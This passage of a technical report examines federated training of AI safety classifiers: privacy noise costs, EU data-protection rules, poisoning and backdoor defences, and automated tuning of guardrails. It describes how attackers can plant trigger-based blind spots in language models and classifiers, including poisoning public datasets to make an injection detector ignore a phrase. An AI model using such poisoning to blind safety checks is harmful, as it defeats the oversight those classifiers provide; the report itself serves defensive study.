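| Length of the noise across 500,000 weights, added once | about 177 | about 0.07 |

The average update can have a length of at most 1. In a model of FGLGuard's size, the noise added to protect it would be small with 10,000 clients, but with four clients it would be at least 177 times as long as the update. Some of the noise would cancel over 40 rounds, but even if all the updates pointed the same way, the noise would still be about 28 times as long as their sum.

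Four organisations therefore can't realistically expect both a useful classifier and differential privacy for whole deployments. They have a better chance of protecting single messages or users, because the noise then only has to hide one entry among thousands.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

Leonidou and colleagues' 2022 study of harmful tweets gives an early measure of the downside of protecting model updates. It used 628 simulated users with 100 tweets each and a small, now dated text model.

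| Privacy for each user | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| ε = 5 | 0.80 |
| ε = 3 | 0.75 |
| ε = 1.5 | about 20% lower than with no privacy |

Below 1.5, training became unstable, and four of ten runs ended with an AUROC between 0.1 and 0.3, which is worse than guessing. The private models also needed about 100 rounds, while the ordinary model reached an acceptable score in 20 to 30.

The guarantee was weaker than it looks from these values of ε, because δ was 0.001. A procedure that published each user's data in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy that δ, and with 628 users it would expose at least one of them about 47% of the time. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but a δ meant to rule out such failures should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

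Lee and colleagues' experiments are more recent and used a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, with six clients. They protected single examples with ε = 6 and a much stricter δ of 0.00001. The table shows the private results beside the average accuracies given earlier for three ways of combining adapters.

| Method | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging | 73.8% | 67.2% |
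| Freeze | 85.0% | 68.0% |
| Refactor | 86.3% | 76.8% |

Adapters make the noise worse when clients train both matrices, B and A, because the model multiplies them. If the noise in B is p and the noise in A is q, the product is (B + p)(A + q) = BA + pA + Bq + pq, which has three noisy terms instead of one. Freezing A leaves pA as the only noisy term, but that method still lost 17 percentage points. Lee and colleagues attribute the refactor method's smaller drop partly to its choice of A, which doesn't inflate B's gradients, so clipping removes less of them.

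The drop in accuracy varied a lot between tasks. With the refactor method, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.3% at judging whether a film review was positive, but from 89.0% to 75.5% at judging whether a sentence answered a question. Spotting openly abusive requests may be closer to the first task, and spotting disguised ones closer to the second. In a further test, every private method failed when the clients' data was extremely skewed, so these methods may also struggle when each deployment sees different attacks.

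Differential privacy reduces performance less when far more clients take part. Mia and Amini cite DP-DyLoRA, which lost under 2% of its performance at ε = 2 with a million clients. This fits the arithmetic above, but banks and hospitals can't form groups that large.

Mia and Amini chose encryption partly because they consider differential privacy effective only at very small values of ε, where accuracy falls sharply. Guo and colleagues' results are somewhat more favorable to differential privacy. Even weak noise greatly reduced the amount of recovered text, although the models also learned less. The lowest noise multiplier they tried was 0.01, which gives almost no formal guarantee, so clipping may explain part of the reduction. Encryption can't replace differential privacy because it leaves the shared model unprotected. A project that needs protection from both the server and other clients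 would have to use both methods.

### Why rare attacks suffer most

Differential privacy makes the result nearly independent of any single entry, which is a problem if that entry contains the only example of a new attack.

Suppose that one deployment has seen an attack, and that the finished classifier would have a 5% chance of catching it if that deployment stayed out. If the deployment takes part, differential privacy with ε = 1 for whole deployments limits this chance to 5% × 2.72, or about 14%, plus δ. This limit applies to any training method that meets the guarantee. When the guarantee covers single messages instead, the same limit applies to an attack that appears in one message. The limit is looser if the attack appears in more messages. Three messages count as ε = 3, which raises the limit to 100%.

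Clipping and noise cause problems well before that limit. In the linear classifier, if every message vector has length 1, the missed attack's gradient has length 0.95 and a harmless message's has length 0.01. With C = 0.1, clipping shortens the attack's gradient to 0.1 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged, so the attack counts 10 times as much as a harmless message instead of 95 times.

The noise is also the same size no matter how rare an attack is. In a training step that uses all the data, an attack found in 300 messages can move the model by up to 300C in the direction that detects it, while one found in three messages can move it by up to 3C. A noise multiplier of 10 adds noise of about 10C, which is small compared with the first shift but large enough to hide the second.

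The experiments above don't show how large this effect is in practice. In Leonidou and colleagues' private runs, half of every client's tweets were harmful, and Lee and colleagues used general language tests with no such rare class. Their accuracy figures probably understate how much accuracy a safety classifier would lose on new attacks.

Making more copies of a rare example doesn't solve the problem. Sangfor's pipeline turns at least 30 real examples into about 4,000 synthetic ones. If the training software treated each synthetic example as a separate entry, one real message could influence more than 130 entries, and its true ε could be more than 130 times the reported one. A more promising approach is to remove personal details from the attack and share it separately from the private training, as text, a rule or a fingerprint with some randomness added.

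### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Clients send encrypted updates that only the code inside can decrypt. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so clients can check the program before they send anything. The program averages the updates, adds noise and releases only the result. This allows noise as low as a trusted server would need, without clients having to trust the company that runs the server. They do have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The released model is still as open to attack as any other with the same amount of noise.

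### Whether updates are personal data

European data protection bodies don't assume that updates or trained models are anonymous. EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), written with the AEPD, says federated learning reduces privacy risks because the raw data stays local. But the AEPD version adds that an organisation must assess, case by case and from the start of the design, whether anyone could extract information about a person from the weights and gradients that clients exchange. A federated project needs this assessment for the clients' own models as well as the final model, whereas pooled training needs it only for the final model. The paper describes the technology and doesn't represent an official EDPS position.

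The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous (EDPB, 2024). For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain that data through queries, must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

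This test may be harder for a federated classifier to pass than for one behind a company's own interface, since every client holds the weights and can attack them directly. However, the Board accepts that a model with limited access may need less testing than a public one, and a classifier shared only among a few organisations under contract has limited access. The Board lists differential privacy as a relevant safeguard, along with tests against membership inference and reconstruction. Passing those tests counts as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Neither the Board nor the EDPS paper gives a value of ε that would be low enough.

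A model or update that fails the test is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies to storing and sending it. Clients would then need a legal basis for each exchange, much as they would for sharing logs, though they could cite the lower risk.

The rules may soon become more specific. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until October 30, 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. An unmasked update might therefore be personal data for a server that could reconstruct messages from it, while the total from secure aggregation might not be. It would be harder to argue that the total is anonymous if there were only four clients.

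## How corrupted data and updates are limited

A federated server doesn't have access to the examples behind an update, so it can't easily check whether they were correct. Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained model behaves incorrectly. The corruption can come from a deployment that has accidentally mislabeled its data, from outside users whose messages become training data, or from a client that deliberately sends a false update.

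### Who can corrupt the training

Even an honest deployment can damage the shared model if its data contains harmful examples. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, call this unintended data poisoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model across ten simulated clients, with harmful examples making up 40% of the data. The share of openly harmful requests that the model answered rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. It rose only to 14.0% when each client ran a small filter over its own data and taught the model to refuse the requests that the filter flagged. When clients deleted the flagged examples instead, it rose to 25.6%.

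Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to filter the data that clients used to train a chat model. Only 56.7% of the examples the filter flagged were harmful, and it missed 26.3% of the harmful ones. It still raised the share of harmful requests that the chat model handled safely from 72.5% to 81.2%, though the share had been 99.6% before the federated training. A safety classifier would need a different filter, because it has to train on harmful text. That filter would have to look for wrong labels, since harmful text does no damage if it is labeled "unsafe", and it would also make mistakes.

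Outside users control what they send and can exploit how the deployment labels it. With self-training, where the classifier learns from its own predictions, one person can disguise a harmful message so that it is labeled safe, then send it hundreds of times, and each copy becomes a "safe" training example. A group of users could also report harmless posts as unsafe. Removing near-duplicates and counting only a few examples from each account would limit both attacks.

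Someone who controls a client has the most power because they can send any update, regardless of the client's data. They can also exaggerate how many examples the client has, which increases its weight in the FedAvg average. The server can cap the example count it accepts, but this also gives honest large deployments less weight.

### A general loss of accuracy or a hidden blind spot

An untargeted attack makes the classifier worse on all kinds of traffic. A targeted attack makes it fail on particular inputs without affecting how it handles others. A failure that depends on a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is called a backdoor. The classifier catches a harmful request but lets it through when the phrase is added.

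Researchers disagree about how easily operators would notice an untargeted attack. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, expect operators to notice eventually, because the model's accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, think a loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows how accurate the model would otherwise have been. An unnoticed loss seems more likely for safety classifiers, because their accuracy also falls whenever attackers find new methods. A blind spot is even harder to notice, because the classifier can score as well as before if the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

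### Limiting what one client can do

Suppose ten clients with equal shares each send a change to one weight. Nine send 0.1 and the tenth sends −5. The mean is (9 × 0.1 − 5) / 10 = −0.41, so one client has reversed the direction of the update. The table shows what five defences would do.

| Defence | What the server does | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks any update longer than a limit (here 0.2), then averages | 0.07 | Harmful updates have to be large to work |
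| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 0.1 | Most clients are honest and send similar values |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the m highest and m lowest values for each weight (here m = 1), then averages | 0.1 | At most m clients are malicious |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.1 | Honest updates are close together |
| Trust-weighted aggregation | Gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server has trained on its own examples | 0.1, if the server's own update is 0.1 | The server's examples resemble the clients' data |

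Norm clipping is the operation described earlier for differential privacy, applied here to a client's whole update. It reduces the attacker's influence but doesn't remove it, so the result is 0.07 instead of 0.1. If the limit is too high, an attacker can still dominate the average, and if it is too low, clipping shrinks honest updates so much that training slows down. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so a fixed limit gives attackers more relative influence over time. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit in each round to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates.

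Krum's guarantee requires more than 2m + 2 clients to withstand m malicious ones, so it doesn't cover a group of four with even one attacker. Krum also discards most of the clients' training, since it keeps only one client's update. Its variant Multi-Krum averages several selected updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods on an image task with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2%, and Krum only 46.9%.

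*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) includes a version of trust-weighted aggregation that rescales every update to the same length, so only its direction affects the result. The reference update comes from a public dataset. This choice would suit safety classifiers fairly well because public collections of labelled attacks exist, although they differ from private traffic.

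None of the five defences helps when honest clients share a mistake, for instance because they all use the same AI judge.

### When the outlier is right

Now suppose that the weight helps to detect a new attack, which only the tenth client has seen. That client sends 1, and the other nine send 0. The mean is 0.1, so the classifier slowly starts to learn the attack. Norm clipping at 0.2 reduces the mean to 0.02. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, and would keep doing so until other deployments saw the attack. Trust-weighted aggregation would probably ignore the update as well, unless the server's own examples included something similar.

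Defences that reject outlying updates can discard the ones that make a shared classifier worthwhile. If an honest client teaches the model that a rare phrase is dangerous and a malicious client teaches it that the phrase is harmless, both updates look like outliers. The server can't tell which is right from the updates' values alone.

Lycklama and colleagues found a similar conflict in experiments with images. They compared blind spots for common inputs with blind spots for rare ones, such as handwritten sevens in the European style. In each round, the attacker controlled one of the 30 or 40 participating clients. Without a defence, the attacker could plant a blind spot with one greatly enlarged update. Norm clipping prevented this, but an attacker who took part in every round could still gradually plant a blind spot for rare inputs. These blind spots worked half the time after 75 rounds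 on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on photographs. Blind spots for common inputs always worked less than 10% of the time.

The difference arises because honest clients have many common examples, which undo the damage, but hardly any rare ones. Adding an artificial mark to common images made them behave like rare inputs, so an attacker doesn't need to find naturally rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that norm bounds can't prevent these attacks without also preventing the model from learning from unusual honest data.

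The paper describes persistent attackers as a minor concern because a server that picks phones at random from a huge pool will rarely pick the same one repeatedly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a group of ten companies, where every client normally joins every round.

One advantage of a small group is that people can ask questions. The server could hold back an unusual update, rather than automatically discard it, while the people running the deployment explain what they have seen, perhaps with a redacted example. This would take time, but far less than waiting for the attack to reach the other deployments.

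### Checking an update without seeing it

Both the defences and the follow-up questions require the server to have each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In the first example, the server would see only the total, −4.1, and couldn't tell whether one client had sent −5 or all ten had sent −0.41. It can't calculate a median or run Krum on a total. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client can ignore the request.

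Cryptographic tools called zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial solution by letting a client prove a fact about a secret number without revealing the number. In RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, each client commits to an update that it can't later change and proves that the update is within the size limit. The server discards any update whose proof fails. It learns only the total of the remaining updates and that each one is within the limit.

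*Armadillo* (2025) describes a neat way to construct such a proof. It relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, while a negative number never is. To prove that an update x has length at most B, the client converts it to whole numbers and finds four more, a₁ to a₄, for which:

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Suppose the limit B is 5. The update (3, 2) has a squared length of 13, which leaves 25 − 13 = 12, and 12 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 1². The update (5, 1) has a squared length of 26, which leaves −1, and no sum of squares is negative. The client proves that the equation holds without revealing any of the numbers in it except B. It also has to prove that the hidden numbers are small, because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value, so large numbers could make a false equation appear true.

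The overhead of checking updates depends on how much the clients can trust the servers. Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023), in *PINE*, split each update between two servers and check its exact length with only a few percent of extra communication. Earlier methods added 16 to 32 times the original amount. However, the two servers must not share what they receive, and Lycklama and colleagues consider this hard to arrange in practice. Alternatively, a program inside the trusted hardware described earlier could calculate a median from the individual updates and release only the result.

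An update can also be wrong in ways unrelated to its size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly, though stronger guarantees take more computing. Such a proof wouldn't show that the labels were right, so a client that trained correctly on mislabelled attacks would still pass.

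### Training a detector for bad updates

Two systems from 2026 look for patterns in the updates themselves. Both protect chat models, so any benefit for safety classifiers is an inference.

In *Safe-FedLLM* (January 2026), Tao, Tian and colleagues trained a linear detector to recognise malicious LoRA updates. They trained it before federated training began, on updates they had produced themselves from harmless and harmful data. The detector uses the changes to the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that an update is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight when it averages the updates.

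The system has three versions. Step-Level checks a client's adapter after each of its ten local training steps. Client-Level checks only the final adapter and averages the result over several rounds. Shadow-Level has each client train a second adapter, used only for detection and kept separate from the shared model. This avoids a problem with the other two versions, which become less accurate as the shared model changes and its updates stop resembling the detector's training examples.

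Shadow-Level multiplies a client's weight by (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of the client's steps that the detector flags. If the detector flags three of ten steps, the client keeps about 8% of its normal weight before the server rescales the weights to add up to one.

The experiment had ten clients, three of them malicious, and the server chose three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the trained models handled safely, according to a check for telltale phrases.

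| Method | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no malicious clients | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Step-Level | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Client-Level | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Shadow-Level | 91.9% | 97.9% |

With Shadow-Level, the models performed about as well as they did without malicious clients. The other two versions did well on Llama but worse than Multi-Krum on Qwen. In the Llama tests with three malicious clients, Shadow-Level never flagged an honest client, while Step-Level wrongly flagged 5% to 12% of honest updates, depending on the data.

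The older defences were unlikely to work in this experiment because only three clients took part in each round. Krum isn't guaranteed to withstand even one attacker among so few clients. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three clients would be malicious. These defences might do better in a group where all ten clients join every round.

Shadow-Level also depends on the client's cooperation. A client that controls its own software could train the second adapter on clean data and send a poisoned main adapter, which the detector never examines. The results are therefore better evidence of protection against bad data than against deliberately false updates. Tao and colleagues also note that every client has to start from the same random adapter used for the detector's training examples, that a detector for one model may not work on another, and that the second adapter requires extra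 computing. In their measurements, graphics memory use rose from about 21 to 41 GB.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, published in October, address attacks that change over time. Their detector learns from new examples of malicious updates at the start of each task. To reduce forgetting, the training blocks changes to the detector that would interfere with what it learned from earlier tasks. The server also compares each part of a client's adapter with that part's past behaviour, and multiplies its contribution by:

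g = exp(−λ(1 − s)D)

Here s is the client's safety score from 0 to 1, D measures how unusual this part of the update is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A client with a perfect safety score has g = 1 however unusual its update is. This is promising for deployments that see new attacks, because an unusual update alone doesn't reduce their influence. It works only if the detector gives these deployments high safety scores.

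After four tasks, the Safe-FCL model handled 92.5% of harmful requests safely, compared with 92.1% for Shadow-Level and 53.8% for plain averaging. Its lead over Shadow-Level was larger after the third task, at 85.5% to 80.5%. Despite the measures against forgetting, its detector's accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 6.5 percentage points by the end, compared with 1.1 for Shadow-Level's. Ma, Hu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or coordinate with one another.

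A safety classifier may be harder to protect this way. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, malicious clients trained on harmful conversations and honest clients trained on ordinary chats, so the detector could partly rely on differences in the text. When clients train a safety classifier, the honest ones also use harmful text, and a malicious client may differ only in how it labels a few examples. Both systems need to inspect individual updates, so they also conflict with secure aggregation.

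### How likely a successful attack is

Many early papers on poisoning assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, point out that to control 25% of the clients for Google's phone keyboard, attackers would need about 250 million phones. They consider it realistic for attackers to corrupt the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or to take full control of up to 0.01%.

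At those levels, untargeted attacks did much less damage. On the image task, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with corrupted data and to 82.9% with false updates. False updates did more damage on a shopping dataset, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. Norm clipping kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most tests, even with 1% of clients malicious. Capping the amount of data from each client also worked well against corrupted data.

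Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a group of 50 organisations and had a small share of their users submit bad data. This had no effect, even with plain averaging. They didn't test false updates in this setting, arguing that an attacker would have to break into a professionally run company and stay there, or persuade the company to breach its contract.

These results are reassuring about a general loss of accuracy when there are many clients, but less so for a safety classifier shared by a few companies. In a group of four, one compromised company is 25% of the clients, the proportion that seemed unrealistic for phones. The 0.1% figure also assumes that attackers are a tiny minority of the people who supply data. That may be true across all traffic, but people trying to defeat the safeguards write many of the unsafe examples. The study also didn't test attacks that create blind spots, which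 require far less influence.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give more reason to worry about blind spots. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but adding 100 did not. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest ones. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

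Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments used pooled data and models that write text, so they don't establish 250 as a threshold for federated classifiers. Averaging with other clients may weaken a backdoor, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested. But their main finding and Lycklama and colleagues' results on rare inputs both suggest that a large amount of clean data offers little protection if none of it contradicts the poisoned examples. Adding more honest deployments may therefore do less to prevent a blind spot than the falling percentage of bad data implies.

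The number of bad examples is also more informative than their share of the log. The deployment described earlier, with 50,000 prompts a month, would receive only eight or nine hateful threats in that time. Ten mislabelled examples would be 0.02% of its traffic but would outnumber the correctly labelled hateful threats.

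## How automated search selects and retrains a classifier

Each time a team retrains a classifier, AutoML can search again for the best model, training settings and threshold. The search is easier when one team holds all the data than when the data is split across separate deployments.

### The search problem

Let λ stand for a choice of model and hyperparameters, and τ for the threshold. The team wants to miss as little harm as possible while limiting false alarms and delay:

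minimise FNR(λ, τ), subject to FPR(λ, τ) ≤ a and T(λ) ≤ t

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, T is the time one check takes, and the team sets the limits a and t. Nobody knows the true error rates, so the search estimates them from validation examples, which are labelled and kept out of training. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes the more common version, which minimises one estimated error and has no separate limits.

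The search can choose a threshold without retraining the model. It can score the validation examples once with each trained model and take the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit, since lowering the threshold never makes the classifier catch less. The table gives an invented example with limits of 5% false positives and 100 milliseconds.

| Candidate | Threshold at 5% false positives | Unsafe content missed | Delay |
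|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.35 | 24% | 20 ms |
| Medium | 0.50 | 17% | 60 ms |
| Large | 0.45 | 12% | 300 ms |

The search selects the medium model because the large one is too slow. A team could instead combine errors and delay into one weighted score, but then the search might select a very fast classifier even though it misses more harm.

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) divides methods that search for network designs by three features, which also apply to other searches. The search space is the set of allowed choices, the search strategy decides what to try next, and candidate evaluation scores each choice. Search spaces grow quickly as settings are added. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 settings of a small language model, including its number of layers and several learning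 rates. Trying every combination of just three values for each setting would take about 4.8 million training runs.

### Deciding what to try next

Grid search tries every combination, and random search tries a random sample. Neither uses earlier results to choose the next candidate. Bayesian optimisation does, in four steps:

1. Train and score a few candidates with random settings.
2. Fit a statistical model to those scores. For any untried settings, it predicts a score and says how uncertain the prediction is.
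3. Calculate how much each untried candidate is likely to improve on the best one so far.
4. Train the most promising candidate, add its score to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A common measure for step 3 is expected improvement. If the best miss rate so far is b, and the model predicts a miss rate of m with uncertainty s, then:

expected improvement = (b − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (b − m) / s

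Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best candidate so far misses 20% of unsafe content. One untried candidate has a predicted miss rate of 19% with an uncertainty of 1 point, so its expected improvement is 1.1 points. Another has a predicted miss rate of 22% with an uncertainty of 6 points, so its expected improvement is 1.5 points. The search tries the second one because it has a reasonable chance of missing much less than 20%, although it will probably miss more.

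Optuna, a widely used search tool, uses a related method called TPE by default. TPE sorts past trials into better and worse ones, then favours settings that are more common among the better ones.

Successive halving saves time by dropping weak candidates early. A search might train 16 candidates for one pass through the data and keep the best eight. It trains those for a second pass and keeps four, trains the four to a total of four passes and keeps two, then trains the two to a total of eight passes and keeps one. Only that last candidate gets all 16 passes. This takes 48 passes in total, compared with 256 for training every candidate fully. However, it can discard a candidate that learns slowly but would have performed best after full training. Hyperband, an extension, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, with some runs giving candidates more training before the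 first cut.

Neural architecture search chooses a network's structure. Many methods design one small block, called a cell, and build the network from copies of it. Pang and colleagues explain the example of DARTS, which starts with a mixture of all the possible operations at each connection in the cell. It learns a weight for each operation and keeps the one with the largest weight. Developers of safety classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model with a fixed structure, so a search over pretrained models, adapter sizes and training settings is more useful to them.

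### Searching 48 guardrail settings

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used Optuna to tune the safeguards around a chatbot, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and a ready-made harmfulness classifier, which the search did not retrain, could filter the answers in one of three modes, giving 2⁴ × 3 = 48 possible settings.

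Abdulkadir first tested every setting on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna then ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir retested the best five settings on all 150 prompts. Optuna's objective weighted the success rates for malware requests and jailbreaks at 0.4 each, and weighted delay and the share of harmless prompts with answers judged harmful at 0.1 each.

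Optuna found settings about as good as the best in the full grid, and Abdulkadir reports that it cut prompt evaluations roughly tenfold. The grid took 48 × 150 = 7,200 evaluations and Optuna's trials took 24 × 30 = 720. But the retests took another 750, for a total of 1,470, so the reduction was closer to fivefold.

Most of it came from using fewer prompts per trial, which any search strategy could do. Random search might also have found a good setting, since a random half of the 48 settings has a 97.5% chance of including at least one of the best five. Abdulkadir didn't run a random search for comparison, so the experiment can't show that Optuna's strategy helped.

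The names of the filter modes are also misleading. "Mild" blocks an answer that scores at least 0.5 for harm, while "strict" blocks only at 0.8 or above, so strict blocks fewer answers. Averaged across instructions, malware requests succeeded about 50% of the time without a filter, 47% with strict and 44% with mild. Abdulkadir illustrates the benefit of strict filtering with a fall from 48% to 38%, but that is an unusually good result for this mode.

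A more serious problem is that the same classifier filtered the answers and judged the results. With mild filtering, the measured success rate of jailbreaks was between 88% and 90%, whichever instructions were on. But mild filtering replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or more with a standard refusal. If the judge used the same cut-off, all the jailbreaks counted as successful were refusals. The classifier reads the prompt together with the answer, so the prompt probably caused the high scores. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier for both jobs creates shared blind spots.

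The objective also has no real penalty for refusing harmless requests. It counts harmless prompts whose final answers look harmful, and refusals normally don't look harmful. With an accurate judge, a filter that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. A limit on the false positive rate would rule that filter out.

### How luck affects the winning score

With 50 prompts, a measured success rate of 45% has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If all 48 settings had the same true rate of 45% and independent measurement errors, the best would still appear to have a rate of about 29%. The real effect is smaller because using the same prompts for every setting makes the comparison fairer. But Abdulkadir's malware results have a standard deviation of only about 5 points across settings, so chance could explain much of their ranking. In Optuna's trials,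 with ten prompts per dataset, the standard error was about 16 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best measured candidate's gain is overstated on average:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ² = s² + e² and h² = s² / σ², where s is the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates and e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise that varies between them. The factor κ is the expected lead of the best of K random draws over the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.2 for 48. If s is 3 points and e is 7 points, the best of 48 candidates appears to lead the average by about 17 points, of which roughly 14 come from measurement noise.

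Hu and Tang tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In the simplest version, each round kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instructions. When every round reused the same 16 test items, the final scores on those items were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably improve the final result, even when a rewrite had to score higher on both halves of the test items.

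The damage in ordinary hyperparameter searches is usually smaller. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published searches and found that about 60% showed no loss from choosing settings with lucky validation scores, but in about 10% the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. These shares exclude the more than a third of searches that barely improved on their starting point. The share of severe cases ranged from almost none in one collection of searches to more than 15% in others.

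Luck also affects whether a candidate meets the false positive limit. A search for the lowest allowed threshold favours candidates that happened to raise few false alarms on the validation examples, so the winner will probably exceed the limit in use. More validation examples help, but reducing the standard error of a 45% rate to one percentage point takes about 2,500. Testing the winner and the current classifier on fresh examples is a safeguard that needs fewer. When Hu and Tang did this with 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

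### Automating the supply of new attacks

Better settings can't teach a classifier about attacks that are missing from its data. Dingeto (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describes how StackOne, a company that connects AI agents to business software, automates the search for examples. Its classifier, Defender, looks for instructions hidden in tool results. A system called Adaptive Defender updates it in a weekly cycle:

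1. An AI agent searches Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, along with research papers and code on GitHub. It must open each source and record a working example of the attack.
2. The system tries each attack on several leading language models and also runs it through the current classifier.
3. Attacks that fool a model and get past the classifier become new training examples labelled unsafe. Harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags becomes a training example labelled safe.
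4. A person decides whether to retrain the classifier and whether to propose the new version for release. The new version must not raise more false alarms on a fixed set of harmless examples.

People can also approve the sources and the new examples, but most runs skip both checks. Defender missed seven attacks among 104 samples in the cycle of June 14, 2026, and 31 among 54 in the next cycle. The samples were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often Defender fails in use. StackOne hasn't published a benchmark showing how much the weekly updates improve the classifier.

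Anyone can publish a dataset, so an attacker could try to plant examples. Dingeto answers that the system drops attacks that don't fool any leading model, and that a person reviews the retrained classifier against the fixed harmless set. These checks should stop many useless or disruptive examples, but they offer less protection against examples designed to create a blind spot. An attacker could publish supposedly harmless text that contains a distinctive phrase and looks like an attack. If Defender flagged it, the system might add it to the training data as safe, and enough such examples could teach Defender to ignore the phrase. A test for false alarms wouldn't reveal this, because a blind spot makes the classifier flag less. A person who read the new examples might notice the problem, which is a good reason to keep that check.

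Feng, Du and colleagues measured a similar cycle in *BraveGuard* (2026). Their system extracted 32 attack methods and 28 types of risk from 110 papers and turned them into 7,308 tasks for an agent that uses a computer. It recorded the agent's actions, labelled each recording and trained guard models on the results. It then used the guard models' mistakes on validation examples to choose which tasks to create next.

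The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard performed on one set of recordings from AgentHazard, a separate benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 26.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Tasks from a fixed list of threats | 58.3% | 61.5% | 62.2% |
| Tasks from threats found in papers | 74.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| The full cycle | 83.7% | 91.3% | 89.2% |

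Each step brings a large improvement, but F1 overstates how well the final guard performs. About 74% of the recordings were unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 85%. Judging by the reported scores, the final guard also wrongly flagged about 38% of safe runs, far too many for most products. The training and test recordings came from the same agent software. On a benchmark with a different format, the guard's F1 was 86.1%, slightly below the 88.8% of the best guard designed for agents.

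### Agents that train models unaided

AI agents can also run the training itself. Ferreira and colleagues compared them with classical search methods on the same 14 settings. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours on one graphics processor per run. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
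|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | – |
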